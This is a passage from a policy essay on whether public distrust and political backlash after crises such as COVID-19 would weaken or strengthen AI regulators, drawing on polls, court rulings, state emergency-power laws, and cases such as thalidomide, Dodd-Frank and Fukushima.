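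The objection is largely right about routine supervision, provided the regulator has those powers. CAISI has only voluntary agreements with developers, so it needs those companies to trust it, particularly to keep their secrets, even if it doesn't need the public's trust.

The objection also depends on the developer keeping control of its model. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numerical parameters that allow anyone with suitable computers to run a copy. If a regulator found a dangerous flaw in such a model, a fine or an order to the developer would not remove the copies. The regulator would be in much the same position as a health agency, because it would have to persuade thousands of users to delete or update their copies.

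### When the regulator would need trust

An AI regulator's warnings are the closest parallel to public health advice. If criminals used a flaw in a popular AI assistant to steal passwords, the regulator could order the developer to fix it, but users would still have to change their passwords. Explaining the technical evidence might not persuade people who distrusted the regulator. In the European survey, people who distrusted scientists cited scientific research about as often as those who trusted them, and some argued that political and economic interests controlled the research. The New York results suggest sending warnings through messengers the public already trusts, which for AI might be banks, employers or schools. However, that study did not test whether a message from a faith leader changed what people did.

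The regulator might also have to suspend a service that people depend on. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in the country for about a month. Many Italians looked for software to disguise their location and get around the block. OpenAI still met many of the authority's demands, adding privacy information and age checks before it restored access. Legal power over one company was enough to suspend a fairly new service briefly. A longer suspension would be harder to sustain once hospitals and businesses had built the service into their work.

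The American attempt to ban TikTok went worse. In 2024 Congress required the video app's Chinese owner to sell it or face a ban, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. The app, which claimed 170 million American users, went offline for less than a day. It returned after President-elect Donald Trump promised to delay enforcement, which he then postponed several times. Public support for a ban had already fallen from 50% in early 2023 to about a third. A government is more likely to give way when users do not believe the danger is real, but Trump had political and diplomatic reasons of his own, so the case does not show that distrust defeated the law.

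A regulator also depends on reports of problems it cannot see, often from people inside the companies. When the US Federal Aviation Administration asked pilots and air traffic controllers to report safety problems in 1975, many hesitated because the agency could punish them. In 1976 NASA, which had no power to discipline anyone, began to collect the reports and remove the names. It now receives about 100,000 a year. An AI regulator would need the trust of a few thousand engineers. It could earn this through legal protection for those who report problems and an independent office to receive the reports, even if the wider public did not trust it.

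Whether people report harm from AI might depend more on local contacts than on the government's reputation. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* reports that COVID-19 data were more complete in countries where people trusted health workers, perhaps because those people were more willing to take tests. Trust in government did not predict completeness. Someone harmed by an AI system might likewise tell a doctor or a bank before contacting a regulator.

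Finally, a regulator needs legislators to vote for its budget and powers. Research on other kinds of regulation suggests that widespread distrust can make those votes easier to win.

### Why distrustful people want more regulation

Countries whose people trust one another less tend to regulate business more heavily. *Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) offers a simple model of why people might want heavier regulation even when they think their officials are corrupt.

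In the model, some people are honest and others are not. Anyone can start a business, which earns its owner between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely. A dishonest owner also does harm *e* to the community, for example by polluting. In the model, *e* is greater than 1, so this harm always exceeds the owner's earnings. Voters choose whether to require a permit to start a business.

The officials who issue permits are no more honest than anyone else. Honest officials refuse everybody because they cannot tell good applicants from bad ones. Dishonest officials sell permits, but honest applicants will not pay. If an official charges a bribe *b*, a share 1 − *b* of the dishonest applicants can afford it, so the official earns most by charging ½, which maximises *b*(1 − *b*). Half of the dishonest applicants cannot afford that bribe.

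If *x* is the share of dishonest people, the total value of business to the community, leaving out a tiny bonus the model gives to honest owners, is

without regulation: ½ − *xe*

with regulation: (*x*²/2)(¾ − *e*).

The results below set *e* at 2, a value chosen only for illustration.

| Share of dishonest people | Value without regulation | Value with regulation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.00 |
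| 10% | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| 50% | −0.50 | −0.16 |
| 100% | −1.50 | −0.63 |

Voters are better off with regulation once more than about 27% of people are dishonest. Even if every official takes bribes, the permits keep out half of the harmful businesses. People can therefore reasonably support a government they distrust if they expect businesses to behave worse without it.

In the model, regulation also leads more people to choose dishonesty, because dishonest people gain from a permit system by taking and paying bribes. Without regulation, honest people do slightly better. A society therefore moves towards one of two stable outcomes. Either everyone is honest and there is no regulation, or everyone is dishonest and the state regulates heavily.

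The data fit parts of this account. Across 57 countries, distrust of other people accounted for about a third of the variation in how many steps it took to open a business legally. In surveys of individuals in rich and formerly communist countries, people who distrusted companies were more likely to want the government to take more responsibility, but distrust of civil servants made no significant difference. In the formerly communist countries, people who distrusted the government were about 3 percentage points more likely to say a planned economy might be preferable to a market one, and people who distrusted foreign companies were about 8 points more likely.

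These are correlations, and Aghion and colleagues say their evidence is consistent with a causal effect of distrust on demand for regulation but does not prove it. The link between distrust and regulation disappears among poor countries. The rules they studied covered business permits, wages and prices, which are rather different from safety tests for a new technology. Still, the findings make it less likely that a public that loses trust in government will turn against regulation as a result.

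Rules may work poorly even when demand for them is strong. In the example, a wholly dishonest society is better off with regulation than without it, but still much worse off than an honest society with none. The businesses that get permits are the most profitable ones, because they can afford the bribe. This would be a particular problem in AI, where the richest developers tend to build the most powerful systems. In the model, every dishonest business does the same harm. If more profitable businesses did more harm, corrupt regulation would prevent a smaller share of the total.

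A regulator can also fail without outright bribery. A large developer could lobby for rules that only large companies can afford to follow, or hire away the officials who understand its models. A distrustful public might then get many regulations that do little to make AI safer.

### What the polls show about AI

In October 2026, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, up from 60% in December 2025, and only 12% wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Navigator is a progressive polling project, but majorities of Democrats (74%), Republicans (61%) and independents (56%) wanted more regulation. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) also reports majority support for more regulation, along with distrust of large technology companies among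 both Democrats and Republicans.

Many people do not trust politicians to regulate AI. In a late-September survey of 2,140 adults, 23% trusted the Democratic Party more than the Republicans to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said that neither could do a good job (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In the same survey, 67% disapproved of how President Trump was dealing with AI, yet about eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*). Aghion and colleagues describe this combination of distrust in government and demand for regulation, although fear of the technology itself could also produce it.

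Support for a government regulator depends heavily on what pollsters ask. MediaPost's *Poll: Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026) reports that 74% of voters in a poll for a Harvard research centre wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. When Navigator Research asked people to choose the three bodies they trusted most to regulate it, only 33% picked a new federal agency. Independent experts outside government and industry came first, with 48%. AI companies and an international organisation each got 21%, and 17% trusted nobody on the list. People may support a new agency but prefer that somebody else regulate AI. The word "bipartisan" probably also raised support in the first poll.

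Public trust in governments to regulate AI varies widely between countries. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 55% of people trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. The figure was 89% in India, 44% in the United States and 22% in Greece. American Republicans were more trusting than Democrats, perhaps because their party held the presidency.

It is harder to say whether people who lost trust in health agencies during COVID-19 now also distrust AI regulators, because neither Navigator nor Labow reports separate results for them. Republicans lost far more trust in the CDC during the pandemic than Democrats did, yet most Republicans still want more AI regulation, which hints that losing trust in health agencies may not have turned people against regulating AI. But these figures cover whole parties, and the Republicans who distrust the CDC may be the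 ones who oppose AI rules. Even if they support strict rules, they might ignore a warning from the agency that enforces them.

Wide support for AI oversight can also be weak. In October 2026, 21% of Americans put AI among the five issues they most wanted the president and Congress to address. That was three times the share in December 2025, but 61% chose inflation and the cost of living. If a disaster pushed prices up or destroyed jobs, politicians could probably neglect AI oversight for some years without losing many votes, even if most people still wanted it.

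### Trust and trustworthiness

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued since her 2002 Reith Lectures that people should aim to trust only those who deserve it, rather than to trust more. To do this, they need to know whether someone is competent, honest and reliable at a particular task. Clients of the financier Bernard Madoff, for example, lost billions of dollars because they trusted him too much, and a campaign to raise trust in financiers would have led more people to invest with him.

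The same reasoning applies to regulators. Aviation authorities around the world used to rely heavily on the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to judge American aircraft. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China grounded the model the next day and the European Union the day after that, while the FAA still maintained that the aircraft was safe. The FAA grounded it a day later. European regulators then insisted on reviewing the redesigned aircraft themselves. Their distrust was justified, because the FAA had left much of the original safety assessment to Boeing. It also protected passengers better than deferring to the FAA would have.

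An AI agency that missed a dangerous system should lose trust too, at least until it had corrected the fault. But most people cannot tell whether an agency deserves their distrust, because they cannot assess a test of an AI model themselves. O'Neill doubts that publishing more information is enough, since people can use it only if they can understand and check it. The European regulators could judge the 737 MAX because they had their own engineers. Independent experts could do the same for AI if the agency gave them access to its tests and their income did not depend on the agency or the developers.

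## How political backlash takes legal powers away

An agency can keep its experts and budget and still lose the legal right to act. After COVID-19, many American states passed laws limiting what governors and health officials may do in an emergency. The US Supreme Court also rejected two federal pandemic measures, and within a year it had applied the same reasoning to climate policy. Few legal powers to oversee AI exist so far, at least in the United States and the United Kingdom, so a backlash there would do harm mainly by making new powers harder to obtain and older laws harder to use.

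### From emergency orders to political division

The harm that emergency measures cause is easier to see than the harm they prevent. When a governor closes schools and restaurants, parents miss work and owners lose income, but nobody can identify the people who would otherwise have died. A regulator that suspended a popular AI system would have the same problem.

Davis, Dedon and colleagues (2023) explain in *Emergency powers and the pandemic* that most American states wrote the laws behind their pandemic orders decades ago for short disasters, so using those laws for many months was highly controversial.

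Governors of both parties acted alike at first. *Following the Science?* reports that 42 of the 50 governors issued stay-at-home orders within 19 days. Republicans held 26 governorships at the time, so at least 18 of those 42 governors were Republicans.

Voters were already divided. The political scientists Shana Gadarian, Sara Wallace Goodman and Thomas Pepinsky surveyed 3,000 Americans in March 2020 and found that Democrats were taking more precautions than Republicans. But the economist Levi Boxell and colleagues found that general hostility between supporters of the two parties did not rise in the first months of the pandemic, and may have fallen. The existing division seems to have extended to COVID-19, and the parties then moved far apart on it, including on trust in the CDC.

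Some crises change politics more broadly. *Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) studied 827 general elections in 20 rich democracies between 1870 and 2014. In the five years after a banking crisis, the far right's share of the vote typically rose by about 30%, for example from 10% to 13%. The far left gained less. Street protests increased, government majorities shrank, and seats were spread among more parties.

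Most of these effects did not last. In a review for the think tank Bruegel, Cohen-Setton cites the economists' finding that a decade after a crisis, only the number of parties in parliament was still unusually high.

Ordinary recessions had little or no such effect, and deep slumps without a banking crash had a much weaker one. We can therefore learn little from these results about COVID-19, which caused a deep recession but no banking crisis. A catastrophe that brought down the banks might leave a parliament too divided to agree on AI legislation for several years. The same division would also make existing powers harder to repeal. American state legislatures did not face this difficulty in 2021, because one party controlled both chambers in nearly every state.

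### How many states limited health powers

Several groups counted the new state laws, and their totals differ because they counted different things. The Los Angeles Times' *Republicans in at least 26 states have rolled back public health powers* (2021) reported a tally by Kaiser Health News, a non-profit newsroom. *Sentinel Surveillance of Emerging Laws Limiting Public Health Emergency Orders* (Moran-McCabe and Baumle, 2022), from Temple University, used a narrower definition. *Trends in US State Public Health Emergency Laws, 2021–2022* (Platt and colleagues, 2023), also from Temple, counted bills and laws of every kind on emergency health authority, including those that expanded it. *Recent State Legislative Attempts to Restructure Public Health Authority* (Briggs, Platt and Zellers, 2024) extended that count to October 2023.

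| Count | What it includes | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser Health News | States with new laws that permanently weaken public health authority | Start of the pandemic to Sept 2021 | At least 26 states |
| Moran-McCabe and Baumle | States with a new law in effect that limits emergency orders by the governor or state health officials | Jan 2021 to May 2022 | 21 states |
| Platt and colleagues | Bills and laws on emergency health authority | Jan 2021 to May 2022 | 1,531 bills, 191 enacted; 65 limited authority, 17 expanded it |
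| Briggs and colleagues | Enacted laws of the same kinds | May 2022 to Oct 2023 | 42 laws; 12 limited authority, 4 strengthened it |

The Kaiser total is higher than the 21-state count partly because it includes bans on vaccine requirements. At least 17 states had banned these requirements or made them easier to avoid. Moran-McCabe and Baumle's 21 states include New York and New Jersey, where Democrats controlled the legislature, so the limits were not purely Republican, contrary to the newspaper's headline.

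In the largest count, seven of every eight bills failed. Temple University's Center for Public Health Law Research (2023) found that 25 states passed 65 laws limiting authority, while 12 states passed 17 laws expanding it. The most common type of law, with 163 examples, regulated a particular measure such as vaccination or masks. A law could belong to several categories, and this category did not separate laws that restricted a measure from laws that supported it, so 163 is not a count of lost powers.

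Some of the new laws helped health agencies. Davis and colleagues found that at least 19 states enlarged the vaccination workforce, for example by allowing more kinds of health worker to give vaccines. New York required employers to plan for airborne diseases and allowed the state to fine those that did not. Ohio's legislature gave itself the power to overturn health orders, but the same law made the state's quarantine orders override local ones.

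Voter anger was only part of the reason the limits passed. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group with corporate backing, circulated a model bill that seems to have inspired dozens of others. Health departments were too busy vaccinating people to argue against the bills. The loss of experienced staff also made it easier to take legal powers away. North Dakota had no state health director to speak against the bills, because three had resigned in 2020. When the head of Bismarck's health department testified against a ban on mask mandates, she received hate mail and demands for her dismissal.

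An official may also lose influence before anyone overturns an order. Indiana's legislature let county commissioners review health orders. David Welsh, a county health officer there, said people immediately stopped reporting violations to him because they knew the commissioners could overturn whatever he did. This is one official's account. Engineers at AI companies might likewise stop reporting problems to a regulator if a minister could easily cancel its response.

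### Limits that remain in force

The counts include laws that have since lapsed or been blocked, and laws that apply only to COVID-19. A judge blocked Arkansas's ban on mask mandates in 2021. Arizona's ban on vaccine requirements by government bodies covers only the COVID-19 vaccine, so it would not restrict the response to another disease.

Others still apply to any outbreak. KCUR's *Weakened public health powers in Kansas raise outbreak risks* (2026) reports that more than half of the states have changed their public health powers since the pandemic, and that at least 15 laws in 11 states restrict health emergency declarations. Kentucky's law ends many of a governor's emergency restrictions after 30 days unless the legislature extends them. In May 2021, Pennsylvania voters amended the state constitution so that a disaster declaration expires after 21 days unless the legislature extends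 it, a limit that only another amendment could reverse.

States passed about four new limits a month between January 2021 and May 2022, but fewer than one a month over the following year and a half. Briggs and colleagues argue that the trend has reversed, because most of the vaccine laws passed in early 2023 made vaccines easier to get. But passing fewer new limits does not remove the old ones, and Kansas added more in 2025.

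Under the 2025 law, local health officials in Kansas can recommend against public gatherings during an outbreak but can no longer prohibit them, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department (2025). They also lost the power to order a sheriff to help enforce a quarantine, and KCUR (2025) reports that people can now sue them over quarantine decisions. Governor Laura Kelly vetoed the bill, writing in the Kansas Secretary of State's *Messages from the Governor* (2025) that it contradicted evidence-based practice, but the legislature overrode her.

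The backlash can also stop an agency from gaining powers years later. In September 2026, during a measles outbreak, Pennsylvania's health department withdrew 502 pages of proposed rules that would have been the first major update since 2001. WPSU's *Pa. Health Department reverses course on new disease-tracking guidance, for now* (2026) reports that critics compared the rules to the COVID-19 mandates. The proposal attracted thousands of public comments, while a proposed rule in the state normally attracts fewer than six. The department says it will revise the rules and try again. Some of the objections concerned the rules themselves, such as when officials could enter schools and apartment buildings, so memories of the pandemic were not the only cause.

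A law written in reaction to one emergency can obstruct the response to a different one. In 1989, during the AIDS crisis, Oregon barred employers from requiring health workers to take an HIV vaccine if one became available. No HIV vaccine arrived, but 32 years later the law prevented the state from requiring those workers to be vaccinated against COVID-19. Wayne Fawbush, a sponsor of the law, said he would not have pushed it through if he had known. Voters' anger after a crisis may fade within ten years, as it did after banking crises, but a statute stays in force until somebody repeals it.

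### How the Supreme Court extended limits beyond health

Most state courts continued to interpret public health powers broadly during the pandemic. The exceptions were the supreme courts of Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, according to *Reclaiming Public Health Authority* (Adler and colleagues, 2024). Three federal court decisions in ten months extended a legal limit from public health to other fields.

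In *Alabama Association of Realtors v. HHS* (August 2021), landlords challenged a CDC order that stopped most evictions and applied to at least 80% of the country. The CDC relied on a 1944 law that allows regulations judged necessary to prevent the spread of disease. The next sentence of the law lists measures such as fumigation, disinfection and the destruction of infected animals. The Supreme Court decided, by six votes to three, that the list showed the kind of measure Congress had in mind, and that a ban on evictions was too remote from it. The Court added that unclear wording would not have been enough to support the order, because Congress must speak clearly when it gives an agency powers of vast economic and political significance.

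*NFIB v. OSHA* (January 2022) concerned a rule from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration that required employers with at least 100 staff to ensure that workers were either vaccinated or tested weekly and masked. The rule covered about 84 million people. The same six justices blocked it, reasoning that the agency's founding law of 1970 covers dangers at work, whereas people could catch COVID-19 anywhere. On the same day, the Court allowed a vaccination requirement for staff at hospitals and other facilities that receive federal health funding. A narrow majority found clear enough authority for it in a law that required the health secretary to set conditions for patients' health and safety.

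*West Virginia v. EPA* (June 2022) concerned power plant emissions. Under the Clean Air Act of 1970, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets emission limits for existing power plants based on the "best system of emission reduction". In 2015 the EPA interpreted "system" to include shifting electricity generation from coal to gas and renewables. The Court rejected this reading, again by six votes to three, and cited both pandemic cases. For the first time, a majority opinion called the rule it applied the major questions doctrine. Under this doctrine, an agency that claims a power of great economic and political importance must show clear authorisation from Congress.

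The doctrine predates the pandemic. The Court used similar reasoning in 2000, when it stopped the FDA from regulating tobacco. It also suspended the EPA's power plant rule in 2016, so the agency might well have lost in 2022 even without COVID-19. The pandemic added two recent precedents, because agencies responded to the emergency by using old laws in new ways, which gave judges the chance to limit their powers. Adler and colleagues note that lower courts later used the doctrine against the CDC's mask order for public transport and against vaccine mandates for federal employees and contractors.

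### What the doctrine would mean for AI

If the US Federal Trade Commission responded to an AI disaster by requiring every developer to obtain a licence before releasing a powerful model, it would probably rely on its 1914 founding law, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A court would first ask whether the commission was claiming a major power, which licensing an industry worth trillions of dollars surely would be. Judges would also notice that the law was over a century old, that the commission had never used it to license a technology, and that Congress had discussed AI licences without enacting them. The commission would then need to show that Congress had clearly authorised licensing, and the words "unfair or deceptive" would probably not be enough.

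Narrower actions would be safer. The commission could still sue a developer for lying about its safety tests, because it has brought similar cases against other companies for decades. Requirements to share information might also survive. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers of the most powerful models report their training plans and safety test results. That law expressly allows the government to collect information from industry, though Congress wrote it with military supplies in mind. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before any court had ruled on whether the law allowed this use.

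Agencies lost another advantage in 2024, when the Supreme Court decided in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that judges need no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. An American agency that wanted to restrict AI would therefore often need a new statute, and after a catastrophe Congress might be too divided to pass one. In her dissent in the EPA case, Justice Elena Kagan objected that Congress uses broad language because it cannot foresee every problem. Advanced AI is a good example of such a problem, since no legislator in 1914 or 1950 could have mentioned it.

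The European Union instead granted the powers expressly. Its AI Act of 2024 allows the European Commission to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer could still argue that the Commission had acted disproportionately or misjudged the evidence, but it would struggle to argue that legislators never meant the law to cover AI.

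Explicit powers protect officials well against a sceptical court but much less well against a hostile legislature. The Kansas officials had an explicit power to prohibit gatherings, and the legislature deleted it. The AI Act would be harder to repeal than a Kansas statute, because repeal would require a proposal from the Commission, a majority in the European Parliament and a large majority of member states.

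CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute test models only with the developer's consent, so a minister's decision or a company's refusal could end their access without any change in the law.

### The American withdrawal from the World Health Organization

Backlash can also lead a government to leave international bodies. President Trump began to withdraw the United States from the World Health Organization (WHO) in July 2020, and President Biden cancelled the withdrawal in January 2021. Trump ordered it again on the first day of his second term. He cited the WHO's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform, the political influence of other member states and the size of American payments. The withdrawal took effect in January 2026. The United States had provided roughly 15% of the WHO's funding, and the WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth.

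The COVID-19 pandemic gave Trump his main stated reason for withdrawing the United States from the World Health Organization, more than four years after the emergency began. It cannot be the whole explanation, since he also left the Paris climate agreement, which is unrelated to the pandemic. He did not need a vote in Congress to leave the WHO. International cooperation on testing AI would be even easier to abandon, because most of it rests on voluntary arrangements between institutes, not treaties.

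Other governments can sometimes replace part of what is lost. After the federal health department cut its list of recommended childhood vaccines, 29 states and the District of Columbia took steps to bypass the new advice, according to Iowa Public Radio's *As federal government pulls back, Colorado charts independent course with vaccines* (2026). Colorado passed a law that lets its officials follow national medical groups instead. States could do this because medical groups were already publishing recommendations. A state that wanted to replace federal AI testing would have to find its own testers and persuade developers to give them access.

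### The case for limiting emergency powers

Defenders of the new laws argue that restrictions lasting months should have the consent of elected legislators. Jonathon Hauenschild of the American Legislative Exchange Council complained that governors had handed much of their authority to health officials they had often appointed themselves. Support for limits extends beyond opponents of the pandemic response. James Hodge, who directs a centre for public health law at Arizona State University, told KCUR that he was "fine" with more accountability for the most restrictive measures. Davis and colleagues found that at least 41 state and territorial emergency laws already gave legislatures some role before COVID-19, usually the power to end an emergency.

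Civil liberties were also a serious concern. Kansas's legislative leaders defended their bill as protecting the right to assemble, according to KCLY's *Governor Kelly Vetoes Bill Limiting Local Health Authority During Disease Outbreaks*. In November 2020 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Roman Catholic Diocese v. Cuomo* that New York had treated some comparable secular activities more leniently than worship, so its limits on worship had to meet the strictest legal standard.

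Officials also made mistakes under emergency orders. Puerto Rico's government extended or modified its state of emergency 22 times between March and December 2020 and issued 48 other pandemic orders. The next governor issued orders that contradicted earlier ones, and sometimes each other. *Emergency powers, anti‐corruption, and policy failures during the COVID‐19 pandemic* argues that the confusion increased infections and created conditions for corruption. The number of orders alone is not proof of that, since infections also rose in many places with clearer rules.

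Nobody can yet say how many deaths the limits have caused or will cause. Moran-McCabe and Baumle, who consider the laws dangerous, found no evaluation of the laws' effects. They also acknowledge that most studies of COVID-19 restrictions were too weak to guide policy, and that it was too early to draw firm conclusions about how to divide emergency powers between governors and legislatures.

Critics have sometimes overstated how restrictive a law is. Tennessee allows government bodies to require masks only during a declared COVID-19 emergency with at least 1,000 new infections per 100,000 people over 14 days. The Network for Public Health Law's *State Laws Limiting Public Health Protections* calls this threshold almost impossible to meet, because the state's seven-day rate exceeded 1,000 in only one of its three largest waves. But the law counts infections over 14 days, so a seven-day rate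 of 500 for two consecutive weeks would meet the threshold.

These arguments also apply to AI. A regulator that could shut down any AI system for as long as it liked, without explaining why, could protect a favoured company or silence a government's critics. Some legal limits would make it a better regulator, but limits are a problem when they leave it unable to respond to a danger it has correctly identified.

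### Designs that might prevent a backlash

Moran-McCabe and Baumle reproduce six principles that Lindsay Wiley, an American law professor, proposed for reforming emergency health laws. Laws should require officials to be open about their decisions, and orders should expire after a set time unless renewed. Officials should be able to choose between milder and stricter measures. Orders should not discriminate by religion, and people who must obey them should get practical support and legal protection. Governments should prosecute individuals only when no gentler method would get them to comply.

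The proposals are sensible, but there is little evidence that they prevent a backlash. The United Kingdom's Coronavirus Act of 2020 had a two-year limit and a vote in Parliament every six months. Parliament renewed the powers each time, and most of the remaining temporary ones expired as scheduled in March 2022. Parliament did not then take away health officials' older powers. But ministers had imposed England's lockdowns mainly under a different law from 1984, and British parties were less divided over the pandemic than American ones, so the expiry date may not be the reason officials kept those powers.

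Time limits need particular care when the danger has no obvious end. Thirty days is long enough for most storms, but a dangerous AI model could remain in use for years. If an order to suspend it expired because legislators were deadlocked, the developer could switch it back on with the fault still there. A legislature could make milder powers permanent, such as the power to demand test results, and require a vote only to extend a shutdown. It could also set a deadline for that vote, so that its leaders could not end a shutdown by failing to schedule one.

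A published review can give legislators options other than punishing the agency. In the summer of 2021, a few months after Indiana's legislature had let county commissioners review health orders, the governor appointed a commission to examine the state's public health system. By 2023 the legislature had adopted several of the commission's main recommendations, including more money and a legal definition of the basic services every health department should provide. Briggs and colleagues present this as a model for other states. This is one case, and the commission did not restore the powers that local officials had lost, but it shows that the same politicians may be willing both to limit an agency's orders and to strengthen its everyday work.

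Legislators can also decide on emergency powers before they need them. *Protecting the Public's Health in Pandemics* argues that if New York had already had a clear emergency health law, its legislature might not have given the governor such broad powers in 2020, and the state might have relied less on executive orders. The legislature took the extra powers back a year later. An AI law passed before a crisis, when legislators have time to debate it, could similarly specify who may suspend a model, on what evidence and for how long.

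## When disasters made regulators stronger

Some regulators gained their strongest powers because of a disaster. American drug law, bank supervision and Japanese nuclear regulation all became stricter this way, and these cases are the best evidence against the claim that a catastrophe would weaken AI oversight. In each case the government kept working, and people blamed companies or an agency that politicians could replace. After COVID-19, by contrast, many Americans blamed the health agencies and governors who had imposed restrictions. The AI incidents of summer 2026 look more like the first three cases than like COVID-19. Even so, by early December they had led to investigations, bills and a voluntary accord, but no new federal law in the United States.

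### War and the growth of the state

The sociologist Charles Tilly made the general version of the argument when he wrote that "states made war, and war made states". European kings risked losing their kingdoms if they could not pay for armies, so they built the tax offices and bureaucracies that became modern government. *State Capacity and Military Conflict* (Gennaioli and Voth, 2015) reports that England's tax revenue per person, measured against urban wages, rose tenfold between 1500 and the 1780s.

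But medieval Europe and pre-colonial Bali also fought constantly without building strong states. Gennaioli and Voth think the difference was how much money mattered in battle. In their model, two rulers each decide whether to centralise taxation, which is costly because they have to buy off or fight the local nobles. The winner of a war takes revenue from the loser.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why money matters. Suppose one ruler has a revenue of 10 and a rival has 6, and the winner takes everything. If the war is a coin toss, the first ruler can expect to end up with 8. Raising revenue to 12 would increase that to only 9, so a tax reform that cost 1.5 would not be worthwhile. Now suppose that the chance of winning equals a ruler's share of the combined revenue. With a revenue of *r* against a rival's *s*, the ruler can expect

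*r*/(*r* + *s*) × (*r* + *s*) = *r*.

The ruler now gains the full 2 from the reform, which is worth its cost.

After 1500, cannon, new fortresses and standing armies made money increasingly decisive in war, and evidence from 374 battles supports this. Cohesive states competed to build tax systems, while divided ones fell behind. Poland had half of England's revenue in 1500 but only 5% of it by 1780, and its neighbours eventually partitioned the country. Strong states may also have chosen to fight more often, so war may not explain all of their strength.

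Later wars had mixed effects. Few nineteenth-century wars in Europe or the Americas led to lasting increases in public revenue, apart from very intense ones such as the American Civil War. Queralt argues in *War, International Finance, and Fiscal Capacity in the Long Run* that wars build lasting capacity if governments pay for them with taxes, but not if governments borrow abroad, default, and have lenders who forgive the debt or accept something other than tax revenue. *Military Rivalries, Alliances and Taxation* lists other conditions that scholars have proposed, including a state that is already fairly capable and a society cohesive enough to pool its resources.

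The parallel with disasters is loose, because a king who neglected his tax office could lose his country to a neighbour, while a government that neglects its regulators after an epidemic runs no such risk. This research also measures taxation rather than an agency's ability to inspect companies. At most, it suggests that shocks build state capacity when a government needs that capacity to survive and its people are united enough to pay for it.

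### Thalidomide and American drug law

Under a 1938 law, American drug companies had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. If the agency didn't object within 60 days, the company could start selling the drug. The law followed a disaster in which an untested liquid medicine killed about 100 people.

Thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957, caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 babies around the world. An American company applied to sell it in September 1960, but Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept asking for better evidence that it was safe. In late 1961 doctors abroad identified the harm, and the company soon withdrew its application. The company had already given tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors for what it called trials, but the United States had fewer than 20 known cases of the birth defects.

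Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959. His bill, which was largely about prices, was in trouble when the *Washington Post* reported Kelsey's story in July 1962. Congress then passed a revised version unanimously, and President Kennedy signed it in October. The law required companies to prove with well-controlled studies that a drug worked, and barred them from selling it until the FDA approved it. Both requirements are still in force, although Congress and the FDA have added faster routes to approval.

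The requirement to prove effectiveness had little to do with what went wrong with thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative. Kelsey had blocked the drug under the old safety law. The disaster saved a bill that its sponsor had written for other reasons. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that FDA reviewers had already been weighing effectiveness during the 1950s, so Congress was partly writing their existing practice into law.

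The disaster also improved the FDA's reputation, because Kelsey, one of its own staff, had been right. An AI agency's reputation could improve in the same way if it held back a system that then did serious harm abroad. But Kelsey could refuse an application, whereas the British and American bodies that test AI models have no power to stop a release.

### The 2008 crisis and bank supervision

Bank regulation grew stricter after 2008 even though the regulators had failed. In the United States, several agencies had supervised banks, and a bank could influence which one supervised it by choosing its type of charter. The Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the firms it oversaw. Those firms included Washington Mutual, the largest bank ever to fail in the United States, and the parent company of the insurer AIG, which the government had to rescue.

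The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 abolished that office and gave the Federal Reserve more authority over large financial firms. It required regular stress tests, which estimate whether a bank could survive a severe recession. It also created a consumer protection bureau, which the law professor Elizabeth Warren had proposed in 2007, before the worst of the crisis. The United Kingdom broke up its Financial Services Authority in 2013. International standards raised the minimum that banks must hold in shareholders' money from 2% of their risk-weighted assets to 4.5%, plus a buffer of 2.5%.

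Funke and colleagues found that banking crises tend to divide parliaments, and nearly all Republicans in Congress voted against Dodd-Frank in 2010. It passed because Democrats had large majorities. A party can pass a law without its opponents' agreement, but they may later undo it. Although much of Dodd-Frank survives, Congress in 2018 raised the size at which a bank automatically faced the strictest federal rules from $50 billion to $250 billion in assets. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion, collapsed in March 2023. In its own review, the Federal Reserve concluded that the looser rules and a less assertive style of supervision had made it harder to supervise the bank effectively.

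### Fukushima and Japan's nuclear regulator

Before 2011, Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In March of that year, an earthquake and tsunami disabled the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. An investigation commissioned by Japan's parliament called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the company that ran the plant.

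Parliament replaced the agency in September 2012 with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which is independent of the industry ministry. Its staff face limits on moving back to ministries that promote nuclear power. The new authority can require existing reactors to meet the latest safety standards, which its predecessor could not do. No reactor restarted under the new standards until August 2015.

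The regulator's powers grew while public trust fell. In an annual survey by the public relations firm Edelman, the share of well-educated, well-off Japanese who trusted the government dropped from 51% in late 2010 to 25% a year later. The survey does not measure trust in the new authority, which had not opened yet, but the authority had to start work among people who had stopped believing official assurances. In West Africa, by contrast, trust in government rose most where Ebola had been worst.

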